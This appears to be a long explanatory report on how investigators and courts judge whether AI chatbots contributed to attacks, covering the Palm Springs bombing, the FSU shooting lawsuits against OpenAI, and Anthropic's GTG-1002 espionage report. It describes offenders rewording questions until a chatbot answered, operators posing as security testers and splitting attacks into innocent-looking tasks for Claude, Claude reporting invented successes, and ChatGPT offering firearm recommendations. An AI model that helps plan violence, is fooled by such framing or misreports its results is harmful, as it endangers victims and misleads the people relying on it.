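The exact value of one third also assumes that AI never prevents a success, which does not hold for offenders. In the laboratory trial, models frequently recommended the wrong materials. In the hacking trial, half of the people with AI had requests refused. An offender who would have succeeded with a manual can lose time using a chatbot or make a mistake by following its advice.

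Facts about the offender can make the estimate more precise. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) derives narrower bounds using such characteristics. Suppose half of the 1,000 offenders are skilled and succeed 20 percent of the time with AI and 19 percent without it, while the other half are novices who succeed 10 percent of the time with AI and 1 percent without it. The averages are still 15 and 10 percent, but the lower bound is now 5 percent for a skilled offender and 90 percent for a novice.

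The choice of baseline has a similar effect. In the first table, the lower bound is 87 percent when the baseline is the offender's own knowledge, but only 7 percent when it is another chatbot. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, proved that one formula gives the tightest possible bounds for any number of alternatives, so it can cover all of these baselines together. However, investigators lack the success rates of real offenders.

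### Clues in a single case

Without those rates, investigators have to rely on the facts of the case. The most useful ones show what the offender could do, or actually did, without the AI:

| Evidence | Suggests a larger difference | Suggests a smaller difference |
|---|---|---|
| Prior skill | No relevant training or practice | A relevant trade, hobby or military background |
| Searches | Fruitless searches before the chat, none after it | The same facts already in the browser history |
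| Order of events | The plan changes soon after an answer | Purchases and decisions come before the question |
| Failed attempts | Repeated failures, then success after an answer | Earlier successes without AI |
| Refusals | The offender gives up or loses weeks | The offender finds the answer elsewhere in minutes |

Refusals are especially informative because they let investigators see what the offender did when the lab withheld its help on one question. If the browser history shows that the offender found the same fact on a website five minutes later, an answer from the chatbot would have saved about five minutes. If the offender instead reworded the question until the chatbot answered, the log shows how little the refusal hindered them. In Aguirre and colleagues' trial, 40 percent of the people who met refusals needed three or more follow-ups.

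When an offender fails several times, consults a chatbot and soon afterwards succeeds, investigators have the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison. The comparison is imperfect because people learn from failing, and the next attempt might have worked anyway. Investigators would want evidence that the offender made a specific change that came from the chatbot's answer.

Copied errors are excellent evidence that an offender relied on a chatbot. If the chatbot invents a part number and the offender tries to order that part, it is hard to think of another explanation. But a copied error is weak evidence that the chatbot helped the offender, and may even be evidence that it hindered them, because following the error probably made the plan worse.

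### The Palm Springs clinic bombing

On 17 May 2025 Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. In June, federal prosecutors charged Daniel Park with supplying material for explosives to Bartkus. Most of the public evidence about AI comes from the complaint against Park and an FBI agent's affidavit, which the Justice Department's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* summarizes. *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (Ding, Tucker and Offenhartz, 2025) adds details from the complaint.

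| Date | Event, according to the authorities |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Park begins buying the material online |
| January 2025 | Park ships a large quantity to Bartkus |
| 22 January | Bartkus asks an AI chat application how to make powerful explosions with it |
| 25 January to 8 February | Park stays with Bartkus, and they run experiments in a garage |
| Days before the attack | Park pays for a second, smaller shipment |
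| 17 May | Bartkus carries out the bombing |

The evidence that Bartkus used a chatbot is good, because investigators had records from the chat application. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104* and a news report it lists say that both men used it, but the Justice Department attributes the questions only to Bartkus. The prosecutors' summary doesn't name the application or quote its answers, so the public knows more about what Bartkus asked than about what the chatbot told him.

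Reliance on the chatbot is plausible because the experiments began within about two weeks of the questions and concerned the same subject. But according to Ding and colleagues, analysis of the blast site could not "conclusively" establish that the bomb contained the material he had asked about. The published details also do not show whether the men tested anything the chatbot had suggested.

Most of the evidence suggests that the bombing would have happened without the chatbot. Law enforcement sources told the Los Angeles Times that Bartkus was skilled in assembling explosive devices (*Palm Springs accomplice fled to Europe after supplying ingredient for bomb*, 2025), and he had built rockets for years. Park had been buying the material for more than two years before Bartkus asked the chatbot about it, so the chatbot can't have given Park the idea. Bartkus also had almost four months between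 his questions and the attack to find the same facts elsewhere.

Bartkus also had a human helper, Park. Agents searching Park's home found handwritten notes on explosives, including a recipe similar to one from an earlier bombing. These notes suggest that Bartkus could have learned from Park what he asked the chatbot about. They would be stronger evidence with a date, since Park could have written them after the two men met or copied them from a chatbot.

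The chatbot may have added to the damage even if it had no effect on whether the attack took place. Bartkus asked it about making an explosion more powerful, and the FBI called the result probably the largest bombing scene it had seen in Southern California. To find out whether it did, investigators could compare the chatbot's answers with the materials and any notes from the garage, and check whether the experiments changed after 22 January.

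A trial might have made some of this evidence public, but Park died in custody within weeks of his arrest, according to Scripps News' *Man charged with supplying chemicals to Palm Springs fertility clinic bomber dies*. The charges against him were never proven.

The AI Incident Database shows how such a case can become a misleading statistic. Its editors refer readers to a "but-for" standard, which asks whether the harm would have happened without the AI. But an automatic classification on the same page lists AI as the entity presented as the main cause, and the intent as "unintentional". Both labels are wrong, because a man planned the bombing for months with a human accomplice. Counting AI-caused attacks from labels like these would repeat the error behind the claim that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks.

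### Encouragement and persistence

If investigators ask only whether a chatbot's answers were already public, they measure what it taught someone but miss whether it also got that person started, or kept them going when they would have given up.

There is some evidence for this in the trials. In Aguirre and colleagues' study, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each simulated break-in. The researchers call this "onboarding" uplift and think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and the motivation to continue. In the laboratory trial, more people with AI than without it started the tasks, and more completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the two groups reported similar effort and frustration, so AI may have helped by removing early obstacles rather than by raising morale.

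A chatbot can make harm more likely by encouraging people to persist, even if they learn nothing from it. The chance of harm is the chance that a person goes through with an attempt times the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose that 10 percent of attempts succeed with or without a chatbot, but that its encouragement raises the share of people who go ahead from 20 to 30 percent. The chance of harm then rises from 2 to 3 percent, and the lower bound on the probability of necessity is again one third.

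Trials are badly suited to measuring whether AI leads people to attempt a crime, because researchers ask volunteers to attempt the task. Hong and colleagues paid theirs by the hour, with a bonus for finishing. People deciding whether to commit a crime face a different choice, and researchers could not ethically encourage half of them to commit it.

In a single case, investigators can look in the chat log for times when the user doubted the plan. A user may write that the plan is hopeless, receive a reassuring reply and order supplies the next morning. If the user had dropped the plan twice before and returned to it both times without a chatbot, the reply probably mattered less. Encouragement from other people also matters. Bartkus had found Park and others who shared his beliefs on internet forums, and Park had come to stay with him. The chatbot questions that prosecutors described were about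 technique, so they don't show whether the chatbot also encouraged Bartkus.

Chatbots can also talk people out of attacks, but investigators will rarely hear about it because those people don't become cases. Case files will therefore contain many conversations in which a chatbot encouraged an attacker or failed to stop one, and almost none in which a chatbot dissuaded someone.

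## When does a chatbot's answer count as a cause of a shooting?

Judges and juries have to decide whether something caused a death even when nobody can calculate the difference it made. Survivors and a bereaved family have asked a federal court in Florida to decide this about ChatGPT. Their suits concern a shooting at Florida State University in Tallahassee on 17 April 2025 that killed Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba. The authorities first counted six other people injured, though several later reports give five. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student at the university, with murder and attempted murder. He has pleaded not guilty, so the accounts of the attack by police, prosecutors and plaintiffs are still allegations.

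### How the ChatGPT records became public

Much more is known about ChatGPT's answers in this case than in the Las Vegas case. OpenAI told the Florida Phoenix, whose report appeared in Orlando Weekly, that it learned of the shooting in late April 2025, then found an account it believed was the suspect's and shared this information with law enforcement. In that statement, OpenAI did not say whether it also handed over the conversations or police got them another way.

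Prosecutors listed ChatGPT material among their exhibits, and the local State Attorney's Office later released the conversations to reporters. *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026), by the Orlando television station WKMG, draws on a copy the station got through a public records request.

Reports give different totals for the material because they count different things. News4JAX (2026) counts more than 13,000 messages over more than a year, while WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim's attorneys claim* counts more than 270 photos and conversations. A message is one prompt or one answer, and a conversation is a thread of them. If 270 conversations held all 13,000 messages, they would average about 48 messages each, or 24 questions with their answers. The real average is uncertain, because some of the 270 exhibits are photos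 and prosecutors may have listed only part of the archive.

### What Ikner asked, and when

Most of the archive has nothing to do with violence. Ikner and the chatbot exchanged more than 30 messages a day on average. He asked about homework, clothes, haircuts, weight loss and dating, and wrote about loneliness and suicide. But nearly a year before the shooting, he asked whether Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, had been right. In March 2025, according to WKMG, he asked about terrorism and earlier school shootings.

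The questions about an attack at FSU itself came on the last morning. The message times below come from Orlando Weekly. The arrival time comes from the *Complaint* (2026) that Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, filed against OpenAI. The times of the first shot and the arrest come from WLRN's *Uthmeier launches investigation into ChatGPT for role in FSU school shooting* (2026).

| Time on 17 April | Event |
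|---|---|
| Morning | Ikner asks how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, and ChatGPT describes the likely response |
| 9:27 | He asks how many victims it takes to get media coverage, and ChatGPT gives a rough number |
| About 9:28 | He asks about that number at FSU, and ChatGPT predicts national coverage |
| Within about two hours | He asks how to use two guns and when the student union is busiest |
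| About 11:00 | He arrives at a campus parking garage |
| 11:54 | He asks how to release a shotgun's safety catch, and ChatGPT explains |
| 11:57 | He fires the first shot |
| About 12:00 | A police officer shoots him, and police arrest him |

The sources give conflicting times. Joshi's *Complaint* says Ikner left the garage at about 11:57 and only then consulted ChatGPT about the shotgun, which doesn't fit with a last question at 11:54. Investigators would need to check the log's timestamps against the phone and the campus cameras before saying what he knew at each step.

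### What the attorney general reads into the log

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI at a news conference on 21 April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) and Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* report his account of what ChatGPT had done, which goes further than the published exchanges:

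| Uthmeier's account | The published exchanges |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT advised on the best time of day for the shooting | Ikner asked when the union was busiest, and ChatGPT named weekday lunchtimes |
| It advised where on campus to find more people | Ikner's question already named the student union |
| It advised what type of gun to use | Ikner uploaded photos of guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked |

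In the log, ChatGPT asked Ikner what he was planning and added, "I can help recommend the right kind of firearm or ammo." That offer is almost as bad for OpenAI as what Uthmeier alleged about the guns, but Orlando Weekly doesn't report that a recommendation followed. According to the *Complaint*, the photos showed guns belonging to Ikner's stepmother, so he probably had access to them before he asked.

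Uthmeier's reading of the question about the student union isn't unreasonable, since Ikner had asked about a shooting at FSU the same morning. But saying that ChatGPT gave advice "for the shooting" implies that it connected the two questions. It could have done so only if both were in one conversation or its memory feature had carried the earlier one over. The *Complaint* mentions an answer in which ChatGPT recalled that Ikner had recently become a Christian, so some information did carry over. OpenAI could establish from its records whether the questions about a shooting did too.

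The transcripts also can't show when Ikner decided to attack. WKMG wrote that his question about the country's reaction "appears to set off a plan", but the log only shows when he first typed the idea, which he may have had for weeks. He asked ChatGPT about nearly everything, so he would probably have asked it about an attack wherever the idea came from. Private notes, web searches, people he confided in and the date he took the guns would be better evidence of when he decided.

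### Which answers he acted on

The evidence for the first two claims, use and output, is very good. OpenAI linked the account to Ikner, he had uploaded pictures of himself to it, and reporters have read the answers. Investigators have to judge separately for each answer whether he relied on it.

The answer about the shotgun is the one Ikner most plausibly followed, but it probably contributed to none of the wounds. He asked ChatGPT how to release the safety catch, got instructions and within minutes began the attack with that gun. The *Complaint* alleges that the shotgun failed to fire, and that he went back to his car for a handgun and shot his victims with that. An examiner could compare the gun with the answer to find out whether a wrong instruction caused the failure, in which case ChatGPT may have delayed him slightly.

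His use of the answer about lunchtimes is harder to prove but could matter more. He reached the garage at about 11:00, spent most of an hour in or near his car, and attacked during the busy period that ChatGPT had named. He may have been waiting for a crowd, or he may have been losing his nerve. As a student, he may also have already known when people ate lunch. The case that he relied on the answer would be much stronger if he asked before he drove to campus and if his phone's location history shows that he seldom went to the union at midday.

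A year of friendly conversation may also have emboldened him, as the *Complaint* alleges. ChatGPT flattered him and helped him with his daily problems. It also suggested that he see a counselor and sometimes that he contact a crisis line. The answers about the attack that the *Complaint* quotes at length are matter-of-fact and don't urge him to do anything. Investigators would have to search the earlier months of conversation for a time when he wavered and a reply changed his mind.

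### "Information that could be found" elsewhere

OpenAI's public defense, as Michigan Public reports it, is that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available from public sources and "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". OpenAI is in effect arguing that ChatGPT made no difference, and for most of the answers the argument is strong. Gun manufacturers publish manuals, and it is common knowledge that a student union fills up at lunchtime. Ikner had a phone and could have used a search engine instead. Even at 11:54, that would probably have delayed him by only a minute or so.

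The defense fits one answer poorly. When Ikner asked about a shooting with a certain number of victims at his own university, there was no public fact to look up, so ChatGPT predicted that the hypothetical attack "would almost certainly receive national media coverage". Anyone who follows the news could have guessed that. But if Ikner wanted notoriety, as the *Complaint* alleges, ChatGPT assured him that he would get it.

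Public availability also doesn't settle who is to blame. Anyone can buy a ladder, but a man who lends one to a neighbor he knows is about to commit a burglary is still guilty of helping, because he knew about the plan. OpenAI therefore needs a second argument. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argues in court that it had no way of knowing about Ikner's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

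To test the first argument, investigators need Ikner's browser history and some idea of what he already knew. To test the second, they need OpenAI's records, including what its software detected in his conversations and whether anyone looked at them.

### But-for cause and substantial factor

In most civil suits, the plaintiff has to show that the harm would not have happened *but for* the defendant's conduct. The plaintiff only has to persuade the jury that this is more likely than not. No one can calculate the probability of necessity here without success rates for real attackers, so the jury would have to judge from the facts of the case.

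Ikner knew the campus, had been interested in mass killers for about a year and had guns within reach. *Trial date for suspect in Florida State mass shooting has been postponed* (Payne, 2025) reports that Ikner is the stepson of a sheriff's deputy and that investigators say he used her former service weapon. These facts favor OpenAI if the question is whether there would have been a shooting at all without the chatbot's answers.

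But each plaintiff has to prove the cause of only one death or injury. Chabba worked for a food service company and was on campus for business. Suppose Ikner would have attacked as soon as he arrived at 11:00, but ChatGPT's answer led him to wait for the lunch crowd. Without that answer, there would still have been a shooting, but perhaps with different victims. Chabba's widow could prove but-for cause even though ChatGPT made no difference to whether anyone attacked FSU that day. The time Ikner asked about the union, and any note in which he had already chosen an hour, may therefore be the most important evidence on causation in her case.

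The but-for test gives strange results when a harm has more than one sufficient cause. If two arsonists' fires merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone, neither fire is a but-for cause, and both arsonists would escape blame. Courts often ask instead whether each act was a *substantial factor* in the harm, meaning that its contribution was more than trivial.

This could weaken the argument from public information, but only if Ikner used two sources. If he had read the same opening hours or gun instructions on a website that morning, ChatGPT and the website would be like the two fires, and OpenAI could not avoid liability just by pointing to the website. If he never visited such a site, the website would be like a fire that nobody lit, and the jury would again have to ask whether he would have found the information without ChatGPT. His browser history would show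 which situation applies. It would also help a jury compare ChatGPT's contribution with the other factors in the attack, such as his access to the guns.

### Foreseeability and the shooter's own crime

A company usually has to pay only for harm of a kind that it could reasonably have expected. Whether a harm meets this test, called *foreseeability*, depends on how specifically one describes it. In April 2025 OpenAI had good reason to expect that someone might plan an attack with ChatGPT, because the Las Vegas police had announced such a case three months earlier, but it may not have been able to foresee this particular user's attack.

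Joshi's lawyers argue in the *Complaint* that the conversations taken together "would have led any thinking human to conclude" that Ikner was planning to hurt people. For most of the year, that argument relies heavily on hindsight. Plenty of students ask about Columbine or McVeigh, and a person who reads 13,000 messages after a shooting knows which ones to look for. But on the last morning, one user asked within a few hours how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, how to use two guns and when a particular FSU building was full. A reader wouldn't need to know the outcome to find those questions alarming.

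To judge what OpenAI could have foreseen, a court would want to know whether its software flagged any of these messages, whether the questions appeared in one conversation, and how often users who hurt nobody ask similar questions. Missing this account would look less careless if a thousand accounts a month asked such questions for novels and coursework than if only three did.

OpenAI also relies on the fact that Ikner chose to commit a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* describes its argument that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information. The law often treats someone else's deliberate crime as an *intervening act* that breaks the link between an earlier mistake and the harm. The main exception is a crime that the defendant was supposed to guard against, as when a night watchman falls asleep and thieves break in.

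The *Complaint* tries to fit OpenAI into this exception by citing the company's published rules for its models, which it says were designed to prevent the harm that occurred. OpenAI's internal documents matter more here than Ikner's log, because risk assessments and safeguard tests could show whether the company had recognized the planning of violence as a danger and what it had promised to do about it. Unfortunately, a company that studies its risks thoroughly may create the best evidence against itself, which gives companies a reason to study them less.

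### Could anyone be guilty of aiding the attack?

Uthmeier's prosecutors reviewed the chat logs to see whether ChatGPT had aided or abetted the crime, according to Fortune (2026). He said they told him that "if it was a person on the other end of that screen", they would be charging that person with murder.

To be guilty of aiding a crime, a person generally has to know about it and intend to help. Someone who was asked only when the student union is busiest, and said lunchtime, would not be guilty, but someone who had read all of Ikner's questions that morning, understood them and kept answering might well be. Uthmeier assumes the second kind of person in his comparison, so he takes for granted the knowledge that prosecutors would have to prove.

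Prosecutors also can't put a chatbot on trial, so they would have to show that people at OpenAI had the necessary state of mind. Uthmeier said he didn't know whether the company was criminally liable, and that investigators would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what". Knowledge of Ikner's plan could support a charge of aiding him. Failing to do what they "should have done" is carelessness, which couldn't support that charge, although some other crimes cover extreme carelessness.

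The most important finding would be whether any OpenAI employee saw Ikner's conversations before the attack. OpenAI says it identified his account afterwards, and its records of staff access could confirm or contradict this. If nobody had looked, a charge of aiding seems very unlikely to succeed. The subpoenas that Michigan Public describes cover policies and training materials, going back to March 2024, on threats by users and cooperation with the police. These could show how OpenAI treated dangerous users in general, but they are unlikely to show that anyone knew about Ikner.

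### Is ChatGPT a product?

If ChatGPT counts as a product, the plaintiffs may be able to win by proving that a defect in it caused the harm, and they may not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. The *Complaint* argues that ChatGPT is a product because OpenAI's website calls it one, the company sells it to the general public, and people download it like other consumer software. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT is a product and that it is defective.

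Marketing language is unlikely to decide the matter. US courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, even though the book itself is one. The plaintiffs therefore probably have a stronger case when they criticize ChatGPT's design than when they criticize a sentence it wrote about lunchtimes. They say, for example, that it failed to connect related conversations, didn't alert a human and asked follow-up questions that kept Ikner talking.

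Investigators could test the design-defect claim with a *replay*, running a recorded scenario again, often with one detail changed. OpenAI, or an expert with access to the April 2025 model, could give the model Ikner's questions many times, with and without a proposed safeguard. If the safeguard usually stopped the answers and rarely interfered with harmless users, the plaintiffs would have good evidence that a safer design was feasible. They would still have to show that a refusal would have changed what Ikner did.

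Two other defenses depend on what kind of thing a chatbot's answer is. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what other people post. The *Complaint* anticipates this defense by arguing that ChatGPT composes its own answers. Comparing those answers with web pages could help test that argument, because the defense would look stronger the more closely ChatGPT copied someone else's text.

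The other defense is freedom of speech. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow has told the court the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct. An earlier ruling in a suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies gives her some support. Judge Anne Conway wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Futurism. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT.) She ruled early in that case, so the question remains open.

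### The cases in December 2026

Ikner's criminal trial is due to begin on 8 June 2027, after several delays. WTXL reports that prosecutors are seeking the death penalty and that the defense still has to address questions about his mental state. Prosecutors can use the chats as evidence of planning without proving that ChatGPT made any difference, so that question may never come up at trial.

No charges against OpenAI have been reported. Florida also sued the company on 1 June 2026, in a suit that includes consumer-protection claims and names chief executive Sam Altman. A federal judge sent the suit back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Later that month, Uthmeier asked for an order to halt the development of ChatGPT (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier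 seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, still described the criminal investigation as a look at possible charges.

Joshi filed her federal suit in May. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Elizabeth Mall has filed a *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* against OpenAI and Altman, and Madison Askins has filed one with the same title. By October OpenAI had asked the federal court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

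A judge considering such a request assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would be enough for a valid claim. Letting the suits proceed would therefore not be a finding that ChatGPT was a cause of the shooting. It would allow the plaintiffs to demand OpenAI's internal records, which contain much of the evidence on what the company detected and what it could have foreseen. If the judge dismisses the suits, that evidence may never come out.

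## How do labs reconstruct cyberattacks made with their models?

The plaintiffs in Florida may need a court's help to see OpenAI's records. But when spies or criminals use a model to break into computer networks, labs often investigate on their own initiative and publish some of what they find. Their reports may be the only public account of what the AI did, which makes them valuable but hard for others to check.

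Victims, security firms and labs each see a different part of an attack:

| Investigator | Usually sees | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Activity on its own network and what the attackers took | Other victims, and whether a person or an AI chose each command |
| Security firm | Malicious programs, attackers' servers and traces on many customers' networks | The attackers' prompts and the model's answers |
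| Lab | Prompts, answers and account details, often across many accounts | Work the attackers did by hand or with another lab's model, and what they later did with stolen data |

A lab sees more when attackers use an agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, than when they use a chatbot. The agent sends the result of each command to the model, which then chooses the next step. The lab's log may therefore contain much of what the attackers saw inside the victim's network.

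### The operation Anthropic calls GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude Code. Over the next ten days its threat intelligence team worked out the operation's extent, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and contacted the authorities. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published on 13 November, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company labeled GTG-1002.

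The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* nevertheless opened by saying that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organizations.

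The operators had written a *framework*, software that divided an attack into small tasks and passed them to many copies of Claude. They also pretended to work for security companies testing clients' defenses. Claude mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found. At certain points it waited for a person to approve the next stage.

Each task looked legitimate by itself, so Anthropic's staff had to put the tasks back together to see the attack. They used Claude extensively to analyze the logs, which is reasonable when there is too much material for people to read. It is also risky, because models in the experiment by Yun and colleagues often filled gaps in an agent's records with claims that the evidence didn't support. Anthropic doesn't explain how its staff checked Claude's analysis.

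### How Anthropic arrived at 80 to 90 percent

The report's most quoted finding is that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the "tactical" work, meaning the individual steps of the attacks rather than their overall direction. Anthropic says it based this estimate on the operation's tempo, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, and it describes two of these in some detail.

One clue is the speed of the requests. At the peak, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second. Nobody can type that fast, so software must have been sending them. But a high rate doesn't show how closely anyone was supervising, because one instruction from a person can set off hundreds of requests as an agent works through a task. The peak may also have been short, since 3,000 requests at three per second take less than 17 minutes.

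Anthropic initially overstated the speed in a shorter post with the same title as the report. It wrote "thousands of requests per second", then corrected this a day later to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate hundreds of times lower. The corrected rate is still too fast for a person at a keyboard, so the inference still holds, but the error was in the measurement Anthropic was using as evidence.

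The other clue is the ratio of input to output. A person who asks for advice usually types a short question and gets a long explanation. Here Claude took in large amounts of data and wrote comparatively little, from which Anthropic concluded that it was analyzing stolen information instead of explaining things to a human reader. This is good evidence that Claude was working as an agent and not as an adviser, but weaker evidence that it was working independently. A programmer's agent may also read thousands of lines of code and change three while the programmer watches every step.

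Together, the clues make it very likely that Claude did most of the routine work, but they aren't enough to calculate a figure of 80 or 90 percent. Someone would have to list the steps and decide who performed each one, and Anthropic published neither the list nor the rule for counting.

### Eighty to 90 percent of what?

AI's share of the work in an attack depends on the unit used to measure it. Anthropic describes two parts of the operation in enough detail to compare several units. In one, Claude spent 1 to 4 hours finding and using a way into a target's network, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude spent 2 to 6 hours extracting and sorting a database, while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes.

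| Human share, measured by | Finding a way in | Extracting a database |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.8–14% | 1.4–14% |
| Steps that Anthropic lists | 2 of 16 (12.5%) | 2 of 11 (18%) |
| Approvals that Anthropic lists | 100% | 100% |

The lowest estimate of the human share of time spent finding a way in uses the shortest human time and the longest AI time, 2 / (2 + 240) minutes. The highest uses the longest human time and the shortest AI time, 10 / (10 + 60). Counting steps gives results within Anthropic's estimate of 10 to 20 percent for humans, but it gives "approves exploitation" the same weight as any item on Claude's list, even though Claude would not have gone on to break in if the person had said no.

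According to Anthropic, people decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper into a network, and which data to keep. The shorter post estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. By that measure, humans were in charge throughout, but their approvals may not have covered every important step. In the database example, human review is listed last, after Claude has created a hidden account for later access and downloaded the results.

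All of these percentages also leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part. The actual hours are unknown, but if people spent 320 hours building the framework and Claude then worked for ten hours on each of 30 targets, people would have supplied more than half of the total hours, even before counting the time they spent on approvals.

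AI's share of the work also doesn't measure uplift, the extra harm that AI made possible. Klein's estimate that the operation would have needed a team of about ten people without AI comes closer, but hackers have long automated parts of their work by other means. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which the attackers could have done with standard tools.

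### Successes that Claude invented

Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. So the operators had to check its results, which used up some of the time it saved them.

This also makes the lab's log harder to interpret. The log includes the agent's own progress reports, and Claude may falsely report that it has obtained an administrator's password. An investigator who counted such reports would overcount the victims. Investigators get better evidence from what the victim's system returned when Claude tried the password, and better still from asking the victim. Anthropic says it "validated" the successful intrusions but doesn't say how.

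The errors also make the report more credible, because a company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would have had little reason to include them.

### No indicators of compromise

The most common complaint was that Anthropic had published no *indicators of compromise*. These are technical traces of an intrusion, such as file fingerprints or server addresses, that others can search for in their own systems. University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* calls them the main detail missing from the report. Without them, an organization that suspected it was a victim had nothing to look for, and other security firms couldn't connect the attacks to any they had seen.

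Kevin Beaumont, the security researcher who had also criticized the 80 percent ransomware figure, suspected that Anthropic was avoiding scrutiny. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that Anthropic had not answered the publication's requests for technical information. In response to the criticism, Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic was sharing indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it, but didn't want to make them public.

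Private sharing can protect many organizations, and Anthropic had already notified those it knew were affected. But private sharing doesn't reach victims that Anthropic missed and that have no sharing agreement. Secrecy also probably did little to keep the attackers from learning they had been detected, since Anthropic had banned their accounts and publicly announced the investigation.

Still, a full list of indicators would not have let outsiders test the claim that drew the most attention, that AI did 80 percent of the work. A server address can help establish that an attack happened and whom it hit, but not how much of it AI carried out. To check that, outsiders would need prompts, tool logs and examples of failures, which Easterly also asked for. An independent examiner could read these confidentially, so Anthropic would not have to publish instructions that other attackers could use.

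### Why Anthropic blamed China

*Attribution* is a conclusion about who was behind an act, stated with a level of confidence. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible, but its report didn't explain why. Klein later said that the group's infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers, and that its targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. He added that the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence that he couldn't disclose.

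The working hours are the weakest of these clues. Several other countries share China's time zone, and attackers elsewhere could keep Chinese office hours to appear to be in China. Overlapping infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, because an outsider is less likely to control servers that a known group has used. But its strength depends on which servers were involved and what kind of overlap there was, and Anthropic published neither, so readers have to trust the company's judgment on this point.

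Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would use a closely monitored American model instead of building their own, and suggested they wanted to be seen. A simpler explanation is that they thought Claude was the best tool. Their choice looks less strange now that Anthropic has described other Chinese-speaking hackers and a suspected Russian spy using Claude at length.

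### Ordinary tools and commercial motives

Anthropic acknowledged that the group relied overwhelmingly on freely available hacking tools. Beaumont took this to mean that the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) added that defenders can already detect such tools easily, and questioned the value of the automation when so few attacks succeeded. More might have succeeded if people had done the work.

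The low success rate is evidence against a dramatic reading of the case, but without a comparison it doesn't show that AI was useless. A handful of successes out of 30 would be poor for ten skilled people but excellent for one operator. The use of ordinary tools doesn't rule out a large effect either, because Anthropic's claim was about the speed and labor of combining them.

The 90 percent figure is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the completed work Claude did. It doesn't measure how often Claude refused or failed along the way. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, misread the figure when he asked why models would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when other users get refusals and nonsense.

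Others saw a commercial motive. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models itself, so it also had a stake. Anthropic does benefit if people believe that attackers now have AI and defenders need it too, and its report ends by recommending AI for defense. That interest is a reason to want the underlying evidence, but it doesn't make the findings false.

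Months later, Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) still described the operation as disputed and known only through Anthropic's own monitoring.

### What Anthropic published in September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report gives outsiders more detail. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and for several of them it lists indicators of compromise, including network addresses, web domains and Telegram group identifiers. It also names malicious programs and some of the operators' aliases. Anthropic describes these selected cases as its most notable and novel, so they don't show what misuse typically looks like.

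The best test of the new approach is GTG-20006, a spying operation against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its targets included ministries, embassies and makers of drone parts. The operators broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels and used that access to send malware to guests. Microsoft had already described the same hotel attacks from the targets' side.

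| | Microsoft (2026), 31 July | Anthropic, September |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the attackers | Storm-2945 | GTG-20006 |
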